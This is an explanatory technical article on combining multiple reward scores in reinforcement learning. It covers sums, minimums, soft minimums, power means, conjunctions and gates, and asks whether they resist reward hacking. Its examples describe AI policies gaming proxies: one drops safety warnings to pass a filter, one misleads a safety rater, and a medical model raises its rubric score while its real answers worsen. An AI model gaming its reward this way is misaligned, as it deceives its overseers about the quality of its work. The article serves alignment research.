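# Can Minimum or Conjunctive Aggregation Make Reward Functions Robust to Exploitation?

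## Reward functions, proxies and exploitation

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. A system acts, a program scores the action, and the training procedure adjusts the system to make high-scoring actions more likely. The rule that produces the score is the reward function. Designers usually want several things at once, so they measure each one and combine the measurements, most often by adding them. Since at least 2016, researchers have asked whether other ways of combining them, such as taking the lowest measurement or requiring all of them to be good, would make a reward function harder to exploit.

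The designer of an assistant, a language model that answers questions from the public, might want its answers to be correct, brief and safe. For each of these three sub-objectives, the designer builds a checker that returns a score between 0 and 1. A program compares the final answer with an answer key. A counter gives 1 to any response under 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) and 0 to the rest. A second model rates how safe the response is. A combining rule, which many papers call an aggregation rule, then turns the three scores into one reward. Under plain addition, a correct, brief response with a safety score of 0.5 earns 2.5.

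The assistant is a policy π, which assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible response y for each prompt x. The value of a policy, J(π), is its average reward over prompts and responses. For a robot that takes many steps, J is the expected sum of the rewards at each step, with later rewards usually counting for less. The assistant gives one response and receives one reward, so its sum has a single term.

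### Proxies and Goodhart's law

None of the three checkers measures exactly what the designer wants. The answer key checks only the last line, not the reasoning above it. A response can be short because it is concise or because it leaves out much of what it should cover. The true objective is what the designer wants, whether or not any score measures it. A proxy is a measurable stand-in that training optimises in its place. Designers rely on proxies because they seldom have anything better, as OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* explains. It describes an agent that learned a boat-racing game and scored on average 20 percent higher than human players by circling to collect power-ups instead of following the track.

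In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down when somebody uses it to control something. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin reformulated the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularised it. Goodhart's law now usually takes the form "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates it with an office-cleaning robot. Ordinarily, a cleaner who does more cleaning uses more bleach, but a robot rewarded for using bleach may pour it down the drain.

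*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four ways the breakdown can happen, which David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant had distinguished. Regressional Goodhart requires only an imperfect correlation, because some of the highest-scoring responses rank there because of measurement error. Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation leaves the range in which the correlation held. For example, responses of 150 tokens may well be better than responses of 400, but that is little evidence about responses of 8. Causal Goodhart arises when the proxy and the goal share a cause. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of informative answers that happen to be both long and good, so that selecting for length yields longer answers of the same quality. Adversarial Goodhart occurs when a policy actively manipulates the measurement, for instance by writing text that misleads the model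 that rates safety.

The damage from optimizing a proxy depends on how its errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a simple model, M = G + ξ, where G is the goal, M the measure and ξ the discrepancy between them. If the discrepancies follow a normal distribution, Goodhart's law is very weak. If they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, extreme discrepancies are more common than extreme values of the goal. M and G then become negatively correlated among the top values of M, where a higher score is evidence of a worse result.

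### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in a way that lowers the true objective. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea its first formal definition, and the definition turns on a reversal of order. Let R₁ be the proxy reward and R₂ the true reward, and let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the values of a policy π under each. The pair is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

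J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Moving from π to π′ increases the proxy reward but decreases the true reward. The pair of reward functions is unhackable if no two policies in the set reverse in this way. Ties are allowed, so an unhackable proxy may rate two policies equally when their true rewards differ, as long as it never ranks them in the opposite order.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans houses. The owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at one point each, but rewards the robot only for the attic. Cleaning only the attic has a proxy value of 1 and a true value of 1, while cleaning the bedroom and kitchen has a proxy value of 0 and a true value of 2. The proxy and true rewards rank these two plans in opposite orders, so the pair of reward functions is hackable. If the owner instead rewarded the robot for the attic and the bedroom, the two reward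 functions would not rank any two of the robot's eight possible cleaning plans in opposite orders.

The same arithmetic applies to the assistant. Suppose the safety checker is a crude filter that looks for alarming words. One policy warns users plainly about mixing cleaning products. Careful readers would call 90 percent of its responses safe, but only 70 percent pass the filter. Another policy drops the warnings. Readers would call 60 percent of its responses safe, but 95 percent pass, so training on the filter favours this second policy.

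Skalse and colleagues note that hackability makes hacking possible but far from guaranteed. The condition is also very easy to meet, since they prove that, over the set of all policies, any non-constant proxy is hackable unless it ranks policies exactly as a non-constant true reward does. Because what matters in practice is which policies optimisation produces, *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower definition for rewards built from several scores: every policy that is optimal for the combined reward must be worse, by the true reward, than some policy that earns less combined reward. The combining rule affects only J₁ in such definitions, so replacing a sum with a minimum changes how the proxy ranks policies but not how the true reward ranks them.

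*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives a medical example of the reversal in a trained language model. The reward came from a rubric, a checklist of written criteria that a judge model applies to each response. Training a model of about four billion parameters raised its rubric score on a health benchmark from 26.6 to 32.1. On criteria that physicians had written and that training never used, its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Two judge models that compared the answers without any rubric also rated the untrained model higher, one in about two-thirds of comparisons and the other in more than nine-tenths. This supports the held-out result, which could otherwise be doubted because the physicians' criteria are also a proxy and were applied by a model.

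### How training uses the reward

A language model has billions of adjustable parameters, written θ, and training has to find out which way to move each of them. The checkers offer no direct help: an answer key returns 0 or 1 and has no slope to follow. Policy gradient methods get round this by differentiating the probability of a response instead of its reward. The average reward is the sum over responses of probability times reward, and the gradient of a probability π equals π times the gradient of log π. It follows that

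∇J(θ) = E[ R(x, y) ∇ log π(y | x) ],

where E is an average over responses drawn from the policy itself. In practice the trainer samples some responses, looks up their rewards, and shifts the parameters so that each response becomes more likely in proportion to its reward. Subtracting a fixed baseline from every reward leaves this average unchanged, because the probabilities always sum to one, and a well-chosen baseline makes the estimate much less noisy. The reward minus the baseline is the advantage. Responses with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

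Older practice took the baseline from a second trained network, often about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which does without it. For each prompt GRPO samples a group of responses and compares them with one another. If the group's rewards are r₁, …, r_G, the advantage of response i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r),

the reward minus the group mean, divided by the group standard deviation. (Implementations often add a small constant to the denominator so as never to divide by zero.) *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used groups of 8.

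Suppose the assistant gives eight responses to a prompt, and the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. If four are correct, each correct response has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. If only one is correct, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so the correct response gets +2.65 and each wrong one −0.38. Training therefore reinforces a rare success strongly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this as a bias with trade-offs, since it gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all responses succeed or nearly all fail. Dividing by the standard deviation also cancels any overall scale, so multiplying the whole reward by ten doesn't change the advantages, although multiplying one score by ten before combining it with the others can change them a great deal.

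When all eight responses earn the same reward, every numerator is zero, and so is every advantage. *DAPO* (2025) points out that this happens when every response is correct. It also happens when every response fails. Standard GRPO's penalty for moving the policy away from its starting point still applies, but it carries no information about which responses were better. *MR-IQA-2* (2026), a paper on training models to judge image quality, counted 3,282 such groups among 20,832, or 15.75 percent. Discarding them and sampling again removed the problem but required 1.87 times as many sampled responses and about 40 percent more training time, which the paper judged to be too much. A combining rule that returns zero for most responses will tend to produce more such groups.

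### Different goals and repeated measurements

The assistant's three scores measure different goals. So do the mathematics rewards in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026), which separately score an answer's accuracy, format and length. Scores for different goals can disagree without any of them being wrong. For example, Li and colleagues print a model's solution to a remainder problem that reaches the right answer in 205 tokens when the brevity limit is 200, so it deserves full marks for correctness and none for brevity.

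Suppose the designer distrusts the safety checker and installs three, built by different teams, to rate the same response. They return 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. These are repeated measurements of one goal, the response's safety, so at least one rating is wrong. A common version of this in language-model training is an ensemble of reward models, each trained on human or AI preferences to predict how good a response is.

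When several checkers measure the same quantity, their minimum is a cautious estimate of it. If checker k's score is G + ξₖ, where G is the response's true safety and ξₖ is the checker's error, the lowest score is G plus the lowest error. With three checkers, a response that gets inflated scores from one or two of them therefore gains nothing as long as the third rates it accurately. But if all the checkers share an error c, the lowest score is G + c plus the lowest remaining error, and using the average or median instead would not remove c. Li and colleagues, summarising earlier work, note that reward-model ensembles do share systematic errors, so they reduce hacking without eliminating it.

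When the scores measure different goals, taking their minimum sets a priority, that brevity cannot make up for a wrong answer, rather than estimating a quantity. This does not protect against a faulty score. If the answer key accepts a wrong answer, the correctness score is 1, and the minimum of the three scores is as mistaken as their sum. Conversely, taking the lowest of three safety ratings does not stop a policy from trading safety for brevity if the designer then adds the safety and brevity scores.

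It is sometimes unclear whether two scores measure the same goal or different ones. A medical rubric may contain one item for sending the patient to hospital and another for advising fluids, and its writer may think of both as signs of good advice. One test is whether the two scores could differ without either being wrong. Here they could, since a response can contain one piece of advice and not the other, so the items should be treated as different goals when combining them. A reward may also have both structures, e.g. three sub-objectives with three checkers each. The rule for combining the checkers within each set and the rule for combining the sub-objectives are then separate decisions.

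### The 2016 suggestion

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* lists combining several reward functions among ten tentative approaches to reward hacking. Amodei and colleagues wrote that such a combination "may be more difficult to hack and more robust", and proposed "averaging, taking the minimum, taking quantiles, or something else entirely". They did not say which method they expected to work best, and they reported no experiment on the approach. They also warned that some bad behaviours may still affect all the reward functions "in a correlated manner".

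Amodei and colleagues had in mind repeated measurements of one thing, either several physical implementations of one mathematical function or several proxies for one informal objective. If their cleaning robot is rewarded according to the lowest of three cameras' scores for how clean the room looks, covering one lens no longer helps, because the other two cameras still show the mess. But throwing a rug over the mess raises all three scores, and therefore the minimum. The 2016 passage does not discuss goals that differ, as when an assistant neglects correctness in order to be brief, so taking a minimum over different goals needs its own justification.

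## Sums, minimums, products and gates

If the assistant's three checkers return graded scores, a response with one slip in its reasoning might get 0.6 for correctness. The combining rule is a function f of the response's scores x₁, …, xₙ, one for each of the n sub-objectives. The common rules differ mainly in how much a high score can make up for a low one.

### Definitions

A weighted sum is w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, where the designer fixes a weight wᵢ for each sub-objective. If the weights add up to 1, the result is a weighted average. Most rubric rewards are weighted sums. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a judge model returns 1 or 0 for each criterion, and criteria that describe something to avoid have negative weights. The trainer adds the weights of the criteria that got a 1, divides by the total of the positive weights, and clips the result to between 0 and 1.

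The minimum is the lowest score, and the product is all the scores multiplied together. The geometric mean is the nth root of the product. For a fixed number of scores, the product and the geometric mean rank responses identically, but their sizes differ. For example, ten scores of 0.9 have a product of 0.35 and a geometric mean of 0.9. El Mabsout, Abdelgawad and Mancuso (2025) design rewards for robot control in *Closing the Intent-to-Behavior Gap via Fulfillment Priority Logic*. They prefer means because they think combining a score x with itself should give x again, whereas the product gives x².

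A 0/1 conjunction sets a threshold for each score and pays 1 if every score reaches its threshold and 0 otherwise. When the scores are already 0 or 1, the minimum, the product and the geometric mean all equal the conjunction. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also proposes a hybrid, which sorts a rubric's criteria into K groups and pays

R = (W₁c₁ + … + W_K c_K) / (W₁ + … + W_K).

Here c_k is 1 if every criterion in group k holds and 0 otherwise, and W_k is the total weight of the group, ignoring signs. A criterion with a negative weight holds when the response avoids the behaviour it describes. Each group also has a failure clause, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit. Meeting the other criteria in a group cannot make up for missing one. The groups' credits are still summed, so a response can make up for failing one group by passing another, but there are only two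 to five groups to trade off instead of a long list of criteria.

The soft minimum is

S = −T log( (1/n) Σ exp(−xᵢ/T) ),

where T, the temperature, is a positive number that sets the sharpness. As T grows, S approaches the average, and as T shrinks towards zero, S approaches the minimum. It always lies between the lowest score and the lowest score plus T log n. With three scores and T = 0.1, it can therefore exceed the minimum by at most 0.11. Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, use this rule to train language models, with k = 1/T as the sharpness.

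Montero and colleagues show that when the scores are close together, the soft minimum is roughly their average minus their variance divided by 2T. They also test this approximation as a rule of its own, and it behaves differently from the soft minimum when the scores are far apart. For scores of 0.2 and 0.9 and T = 0.1, the soft minimum is 0.27, but the approximation gives −0.06, which is below both scores. Raising the 0.9 would then lower the reward, because the variance term would grow faster than the average, whereas raising a score never lowers the soft minimum.

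A gate treats one sub-objective as primary and makes credit for the others depend on it. The gate of Li and colleagues, written for a primary score x_P and one auxiliary score x_A, is

f = x_P (1 + λx_A) / (1 + λ),

where λ sets how much the auxiliary score matters. Let correctness be primary and brevity auxiliary, let both be 0 or 1, and let λ = 1. A correct, brief response earns 1, a correct but long one earns 0.5, and a wrong one earns 0 whether it is brief or not. The minimum would pay the correct, long response nothing, and the average would pay the brief, wrong one 0.5. Li and colleagues call a rule symmetric if swapping the scores never changes the reward. The equal-weight sum, the minimum, the product and the soft minimum are all symmetric, but a gate is not.

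*CONCUR* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) starts from a gate built with a minimum. If the primary score is below 0.5, the trainer caps each gated auxiliary score at the primary score. Otherwise, it leaves the auxiliary scores unchanged. For example, if correctness is the primary score, a response with 0.3 for correctness and 0.9 for brevity gets 0.3 for brevity, whereas one with 0.6 and 0.9 keeps its 0.9. The trainer then sums the scores as usual.

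### The family between the average and the minimum

Several of these rules are members of one family, the power mean with exponent p:

M_p = ( (1/n) Σ xᵢᵖ )^(1/p).

The power mean is the average at p = 1 and the harmonic mean at p = −1, and it approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0. It approaches the minimum as p falls towards minus infinity and the maximum as p rises towards infinity. For scores of 0.2 and 0.9, the power mean is 0.55 at p = 1, 0.42 at p = 0, 0.33 at p = −1 and 0.24 at p = −4, approaching the minimum of 0.2. *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (2026) describes the exponent as an optimism parameter. *Projection Optimization* (2025) applies the same family to several reward models at once, with the linear sum at p = 1 and the worst-case reward at minus infinity.

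El Mabsout and colleagues prove a bound that makes the exponent easier to interpret. If n scores between 0 and 1 have a power mean of y, then the lowest of them is at least

( n(yᵖ − 1) + 1 )^(1/p).

If two scores have a power mean of 0.9, each must be at least 0.80 under the average and 0.83 at p = −2. (The paper's worked example gives 0.38 for the second case, but its formula gives 0.83.) The choice of exponent therefore matters little for two scores at this level, but it matters more for ten. An average of 0.9 over ten scores allows one of them to be zero, whereas a power mean of 0.9 at p = −2 guarantees at least 0.55 on each, and a minimum of 0.9 guarantees 0.9. The ten-score case is more relevant to rubrics, which often have ten or more criteria.

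The soft minimum also belongs to the power mean family after a change of variable. Montero and colleagues show that it equals the logarithm of a power mean of exp(xᵢ), with exponent −1/T. A soft minimum therefore responds to differences between scores, while a power mean responds to their ratios. A score of exactly zero forces any power mean with p ≤ 0 to zero, but not a soft minimum.

### Compensation as an exchange rate

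Compensation can be measured as an exchange rate: how much xⱼ must rise to make up for each unit lost from xᵢ. For small changes, the reward stays the same when

(∂f/∂xᵢ) × (loss in xᵢ) = (∂f/∂xⱼ) × (rise in xⱼ),

so the exchange rate is ∂f/∂xᵢ divided by ∂f/∂xⱼ. Differentiating the soft minimum gives

∂S/∂xᵢ = exp(−xᵢ/T) / Σₗ exp(−xₗ/T).

The denominator is the same for every score, so it cancels in the ratio. The exchange rate is exp(−xᵢ/T) / exp(−xⱼ/T) = exp((xⱼ − xᵢ)/T).

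Suppose a response gets 0.2 for correctness and 0.9 for brevity. At T = 0.5, offsetting a small loss in correctness takes a gain in brevity exp(0.7/0.5), or about 4, times as large. At T = 0.1, it takes a gain exp(0.7/0.1), or about 1,100, times as large. The rate in the other direction is the reciprocal, so at T = 0.5 a small loss in brevity can be offset by a gain in correctness about a quarter as large. Under an equal-weight sum, the rate is 1 whatever the scores.

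| Rule | Rise in xⱼ per unit lost from xᵢ | Value at xᵢ = 0.2, xⱼ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | wᵢ/wⱼ | 1 (equal weights) |
| Product, geometric mean | xⱼ/xᵢ | 4.5 |
| Power mean, p = −1 | (xⱼ/xᵢ)² | 20 |
| Power mean, any p | (xⱼ/xᵢ)^(1−p) | depends on p |
| Soft minimum, T = 0.5 | exp((xⱼ − xᵢ)/T) | 4.1 |
| Soft minimum, T = 0.1 | exp((xⱼ − xᵢ)/T) | 1,097 |
| Minimum | no rise is enough | infinite |
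| Gate, xᵢ primary, λ = 1 | (1 + λxⱼ)/(λxᵢ) | 9.5 |

The gate's exchange rate falls from 9.5 to 0.75 if the 0.2 is the auxiliary score and the 0.9 the primary one, so the gate protects the primary score, whether or not it is the lower of the two. A gate with a graded primary score also allows some compensation between the scores, whereas with a 0/1 primary score a wrong answer earns nothing. A 0/1 conjunction has no such exchange rate, because its reward is flat except at the thresholds.

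These rates hold only for small changes, and since scores stop at 1, a high score can't rise much further. In the example, under the average, a rise in brevity from 0.9 to 1 offsets a fall in correctness from 0.2 to 0.1. Under a soft minimum with T = 0.5, the same rise offsets a fall of only 0.022. With T = 0.1 it offsets a fall of only 0.00006, so for most purposes that soft minimum is equivalent to a minimum.

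A conjunction rules out compensation within a single response, but a policy can still accept a slightly lower chance of meeting one criterion in return for a higher chance of meeting another. This is possible because the probabilities can change by small amounts, even though scores of 0 and 1 cannot. If a policy meets one criterion with probability 0.2 and another, independently, with probability 0.9, its expected reward under a conjunction is 0.18. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* shows that, for its groups of criteria, a small increase in the probability of meeting one criterion raises the expected reward by that increase times the group's share of the total weight times the probability that the rest of the group holds. In the example, a small increase in the first probability therefore raises the expected reward 4.5 times as much as an equal increase in the second, which is the same ratio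 as for the product.

### Three responses compared

Suppose the assistant gives three responses to one question. Response A is short and harmless but mostly wrong, B is middling in every way, and C is accurate but rather long. Their scores for correctness, brevity and safety are (0.2, 1.0, 1.0) for A, (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) for B and (0.9, 0.4, 0.8) for C. In the table, correctness is the primary score in both gates, and the conjunction uses a threshold of 0.5 for every score.

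| Rule | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.70 | A, C, B |
| Geometric mean | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.66 | C, B, A |
| Product | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.29 | C, B, A |
| Power mean, p = −1 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.62 | C, B, A |
| Power mean, p = −4 | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.51 | B, C, A |
| Soft minimum, T = 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.65 | C, B, A |
| Soft minimum, T = 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.51 | B, C, A |
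| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 | B, C, A |
| 0/1 conjunction | 0 | 1 | 0 | B, then A and C tied |
| Gate of Li and colleagues, λ = 1 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.66 | C, B, A |
| Gate of Leng and colleagues, then average | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.70 | C, B, A |

Only the average ranks the mostly wrong answer first. Weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 would correct this, giving sums of 0.52 for A, 0.60 for B and 0.78 for C, the same ranking that the gates give.

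The minimum can favor a balanced response like B, but no weighted sum with non-negative weights can rank B first. A policy that gave response C 60 percent of the time and A 40 percent would average 0.62, 0.64 and 0.88, which beats B on every score. A weighted sum must therefore give this mixture a higher reward than B. The mixture's reward lies between the rewards of A and C, so at least one of those two must also beat B.

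The minimum ranks B first, but a user with a hard question would probably prefer C. C ranks lower only because the minimum treats 0.4 for brevity as worse than 0.6 for correctness. The conjunction's results depend just as heavily on its thresholds. Lowering the brevity threshold to 0.4 would let C pass as well, and raising every threshold to 0.7 would make all three fail.

Yuan and colleagues object to fixed sums because they alias reward profiles, meaning that very different sets of scores can earn the same reward. For example, (0.2, 1.0, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) both add up to 1.8. The minimum separates those two, but it gives (0.2, 1.0, 0.6) the same reward as (0.2, 0.2, 0.2). Any rule that turns several numbers into one will merge some profiles, and the minimum merges those with the same lowest score.

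### Why a minimum needs a common scale and zero point

To use a sum, the designer has to decide how many points of brevity are worth one point of correctness. Where each scale starts does not matter, because adding a constant to one score changes every response's reward by the same amount. To use a minimum, the designer also has to decide whether 0.4 for brevity is a lower level of success than 0.6 for correctness.

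Social choice theory has the same difficulty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, one of the field's questions is how to rank social alternatives by social welfare. Maximin ranks them by the welfare of the worst-off person, and identifying that person requires comparing levels of welfare between people. Utilitarianism adds up welfare, which only requires comparing gains and losses between people.

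Suppose the safety checker's team switches from scores between 0 and 1 to penalties between −1 for a dangerous response and 0 for a safe one. Every safety score falls by 1, so the sum still ranks the three responses A, C, B. The minimum used to rank them B, C, A, but it now gives A 0, C −0.2 and B −0.4, which puts A, the mostly wrong answer, first. Safety alone now determines the minimum, because it can never exceed 0 and the other two scores can never fall below 0. If the team had instead added 1 to the safety score, safety would never affect the minimum.

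A soft minimum lessens this only if T is large. Lowering one score by c multiplies its term inside the logarithm by exp(c/T). For c = 1, that factor is about 7 at T = 0.5 and about 22,000 at T = 0.1. The temperature T is in the same units as the scores, so if every score were ten times as large, T would have to be ten times as large to keep the rule's behavior the same. A product tolerates rescaling of any one score, because this multiplies every reward by the same factor, but the scores must have a true zero and no negative values. Two scores of −1 multiply to +1, so a response that failed twice would earn as much as one that succeeded twice.

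Weights can also do the opposite of what the designer intends. Multiplying brevity by 0.2 makes it less important in a sum, but in a minimum of scores between 0 and 1, the same weight caps brevity at 0.2 and so usually makes it the lowest score. El Mabsout and colleagues therefore set priorities with an offset, replacing a less urgent score x with (x + δ)/(1 + δ). With δ = 0.5, a score of 0 becomes 0.33, so the other sub-objective takes priority until its score reaches 0.33.

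### Standardising the scores first

Montero and colleagues standardise each score separately before applying the soft minimum, so that the scores share a common scale. GRPO applies the same calculation to the whole reward. They did this because differences of scale also distort sums. When they trained a small model to call software tools, a graded reward for correct calls outweighed a 0/1 reward for correct formatting. With a raw sum, formatting did not improve until step 25 of training, but it improved earlier when they standardised both rewards first.

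However, standardising changes what a low score means. Zero becomes the group average, so the minimum is the score on which a response does worst compared with the others. Suppose every response in a group scores between 0.1 and 0.3 for correctness and between 0.7 and 0.9 for brevity. A response with 0.3 for correctness and 0.7 for brevity is the most correct in the group and the longest. The raw minimum is its correctness score, but the standardised minimum is its brevity score, even though the group as a whole does badly on correctness and well on brevity.

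Standardising also erases the size of differences. Leng and colleagues consider eight correct responses, one of which has a lower auxiliary score. Standardising gives that response −2.47 whether the gap is 0.01 or 0.5. In a group with four correct responses at full auxiliary score and four wrong ones, each wrong response gets a total of −1.87 from correctness and the gated auxiliary score. A correct response can therefore receive a larger penalty for a trivial difference in length than a wrong response receives in another group.

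Standardising also removes any priority weights that the designer applied beforehand. Montero and colleagues used a rubric that gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0 and optional ones 0.3, and note that standardising absorbs these weights when verdicts are 0/1. Weights applied afterwards work in the usual direction, because standardised scores fall on both sides of zero and a small weight pulls bad scores up towards zero. When Montero and colleagues multiplied the standardised scores of one weak criterion by 0.2, its influence under a hard minimum fell to 0.30 of an equal share.

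### Unequal gains in rubric scores

The scores that judge models give are seldom on one scale to begin with. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, study judges that express their confidence as the log-probability of "Yes" minus the log-probability of "No" for each criterion. They write the score on criterion k as

D_k = a_k + Δ_k Y_k + ε_k,

where Y_k is 1 if the response really meets the criterion and 0 if not. The offset a_k is the judge's average score for responses that miss the criterion, the gain Δ_k is how much higher it scores those that meet it, and ε_k is noise. On a dataset with correct labels, the gains of one judge, Mistral-7B, averaged about 22 with a standard deviation of about 9.

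Under an equal-weight average, a criterion therefore counts in proportion to its gain. If three criteria have gains of 30, 10 and 10, a response that meets only the first will usually outscore one that meets the other two. Fan and colleagues divide the difference in reward between two responses into three parts: one that depends only on how many more criteria the better response meets, one that comes from the unequal gains, and one from noise. Mistral-7B's scores ranked 99.0 percent of pairs correctly when the unequal gains favored the better response, but only 86.4 percent when they favored the worse one.

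Shifting and rescaling each criterion so that responses average 0 when they miss it and 1 when they meet it is a natural remedy, but it made the ranking worse when Fan and colleagues did it using the correct labels. The share of groups that the average reward ordered fully correctly fell from 75.3 to 70.3 percent, and on a second dataset from 14.9 to 12.4 percent. They explain that dividing by a small gain magnifies that criterion's noise. When they instead clipped every score to a shared interval, re-estimated for each group, and then averaged, the share on the first dataset rose to 77.2 percent. Models trained on the clipped rewards scored 52.2 on a writing benchmark, against 45.8 with raw scores and 43.3 before training.

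Fan and colleagues test only averages, where the offsets a_k cancel when two responses are compared, but the offsets do not cancel in a minimum. Suppose the judge scores a response's sources −5 if it cites none and +15 if it cites one, and scores its tone −30 if it is tactless and −10 if it is tactful. Citing a source and being tactful each raise a score by 20. But even the higher tone score (−10) is below the lower source score (−5), so, noise aside, the minimum depends only on tone. Clipping does not reliably fix this. If every tone score is below the shared interval, clipping raises them all to the interval's lower bound, and the minimum becomes the same for every response.

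Using labels to remove the offsets and gains would make the levels comparable, but it would also magnify noise, which affects a minimum more than an average. Montero and colleagues tested how an unreliable score affects a minimum by flipping a judge's verdicts on one criterion at random half the time. That criterion's influence rose from 0.92 to 2.10 times an equal share under a hard minimum over standardised scores, but only from 1.01 to 1.19 under their soft minimum. They detected no effect on the trained models' benchmark scores, but they tested only one model size and only errors unrelated to the response's content.

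### Criteria that nothing can satisfy

If one checker breaks and returns 0 for every response, the minimum, the product and the conjunction are all 0 too, so GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from. A sum loses only the information from that checker. If the checker sticks at 0.01 instead, the product still ranks responses by their other scores, because multiplying every reward by 0.01 doesn't change their order. The minimum stays at 0.01 as long as the other scores are higher.

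A soft minimum keeps the ranking in either case but shrinks the differences. With T = 0.1 and a fourth score stuck at 0, responses A, B and C earn 0.126, 0.138 and 0.137. GRPO would widen these gaps again when it divides by the standard deviation. But if the fourth score varied by 0.01, the reward would change by nearly as much as the difference between A and B.

A criterion may also be unattainable only for some prompts. In one experiment by Li and colleagues, the auxiliary score rewards negative final answers, but only about 5 percent of the problems have a negative correct answer. On the rest, no response can be both correct and negative, so the minimum of the two scores gives no reward.

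Scale, zero point and attainability all matter when an AI system uses a minimum to act cautiously under uncertainty about its goals. Suppose the system has several candidate utility functions, one of which may be right, and chooses the plan whose lowest expected utility across them is highest. Utility functions have no natural zero, so a candidate that assigns low numbers to everything would decide every choice. The designer can prevent this by setting each function to zero at the outcome of the system shutting down immediately. The system will then act only on a plan whose expected utility is at least as high as that of shutting down, according to every candidate. Changing a function's units preserves this guarantee but may change which of the acceptable plans the system prefers.

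Candidate utilities that share a zero can still differ in how easy they are to raise. Suppose one plan would raise three candidates by 50, 50 and 0.1, and another would raise them by 1, 1 and 0.2. The minimum picks the second, giving up almost all the gains on two candidates for an extra 0.1 on the third. If the set contains both a utility function and its exact opposite, any gain for one is a loss for the other, so no plan can beat shutting down. A soft minimum with T = 1 would choose the first plan, but it weakens the guarantee. With three candidates, a plan could beat shutting down despite an expected loss of up to about 1.1 on one of them, if the gains on the other two were large enough.

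## Does a sum reward neglect of the hardest criterion?

Other things being equal, a weighted sum never gives a higher reward for failing a useful criterion than for meeting it. The case for conjunction concerns what an optimiser does when it can't meet every criterion, or learns to meet some sooner than others. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* makes that case for rubric rewards. A sum rewards each criterion at a fixed rate, however hard it is to meet. An optimiser takes the easiest points, so it can neglect a hard criterion and still get a high reward. A conjunction rewards a criterion only to the extent that the others are met, so meeting the easy criteria adds little reward while the hard one fails.

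### From a fixed rate to cheap points

Let pᵢ be the probability that a policy's response meets criterion i, and let wᵢ be the criterion's weight. With 0/1 verdicts and positive weights, the expected reward under a normalised sum is Σ wᵢpᵢ / Σ wᵢ, so

∂E[R]/∂pᵢ = wᵢ / Σₗ wₗ.

This rate is the same however hard the criterion is and whatever else the response gets right. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compares a correct triage decision (how urgently the patient needs care) with a reminder to stay hydrated. At equal weights they earn the same reward, but the triage decision takes clinical reasoning that a small model doesn't reliably have, while the reminder takes little beyond what the model learned in pre-training.

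In a conjunctive group k with total weight W_k, the payment also depends on the rest of the group. If the criteria hold independently of one another,

∂E[R]/∂pᵢ = (W_k / Σₗ Wₗ) × ∏ pⱼ,

where the product runs over the other criteria in the group. The hydration reminder now earns little as long as the policy usually gets the triage wrong.

But by the same formula, a conjunction gives more absolute reward for the hardest criterion than a sum does only if the policy is already fairly reliable on the others. In a group of five equally weighted criteria, a sum gives each one a fifth of the group's weight. The conjunction gives more than that for the hardest criterion only if the other four all hold more than a fifth of the time. If each of the four holds with probability 0.9, their product is 0.66 and the conjunction gives 3.3 times as much as the sum. If each holds with probability 0.5, the product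 is 0.06 and the conjunction gives less than a third as much. The conjunction always makes the hardest criterion worth more relative to the easier ones, even when it lowers the absolute reward.

The least secure step in the argument is the claim that the optimiser goes for easy points. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes its reasoning as an argument about the objective, not a proof about where training converges. A toy model gives the claim some support. Training changes parameters, not probabilities directly, so the model makes each pᵢ a logistic function of its own parameter θᵢ, with slope pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Suppose the policy meets a hard criterion 2 percent of the time and an easy one half the time. Under an equal-weight average, the gradient is 0.0098 for the hard criterion and 0.125 for the easy one, so training pushes on the easy one about 13 times as strongly. Under a conjunction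 of the two, the hard criterion's gradient is still 0.0098, but the easy one's falls to 0.005, which leaves the hard criterion with the larger gradient.

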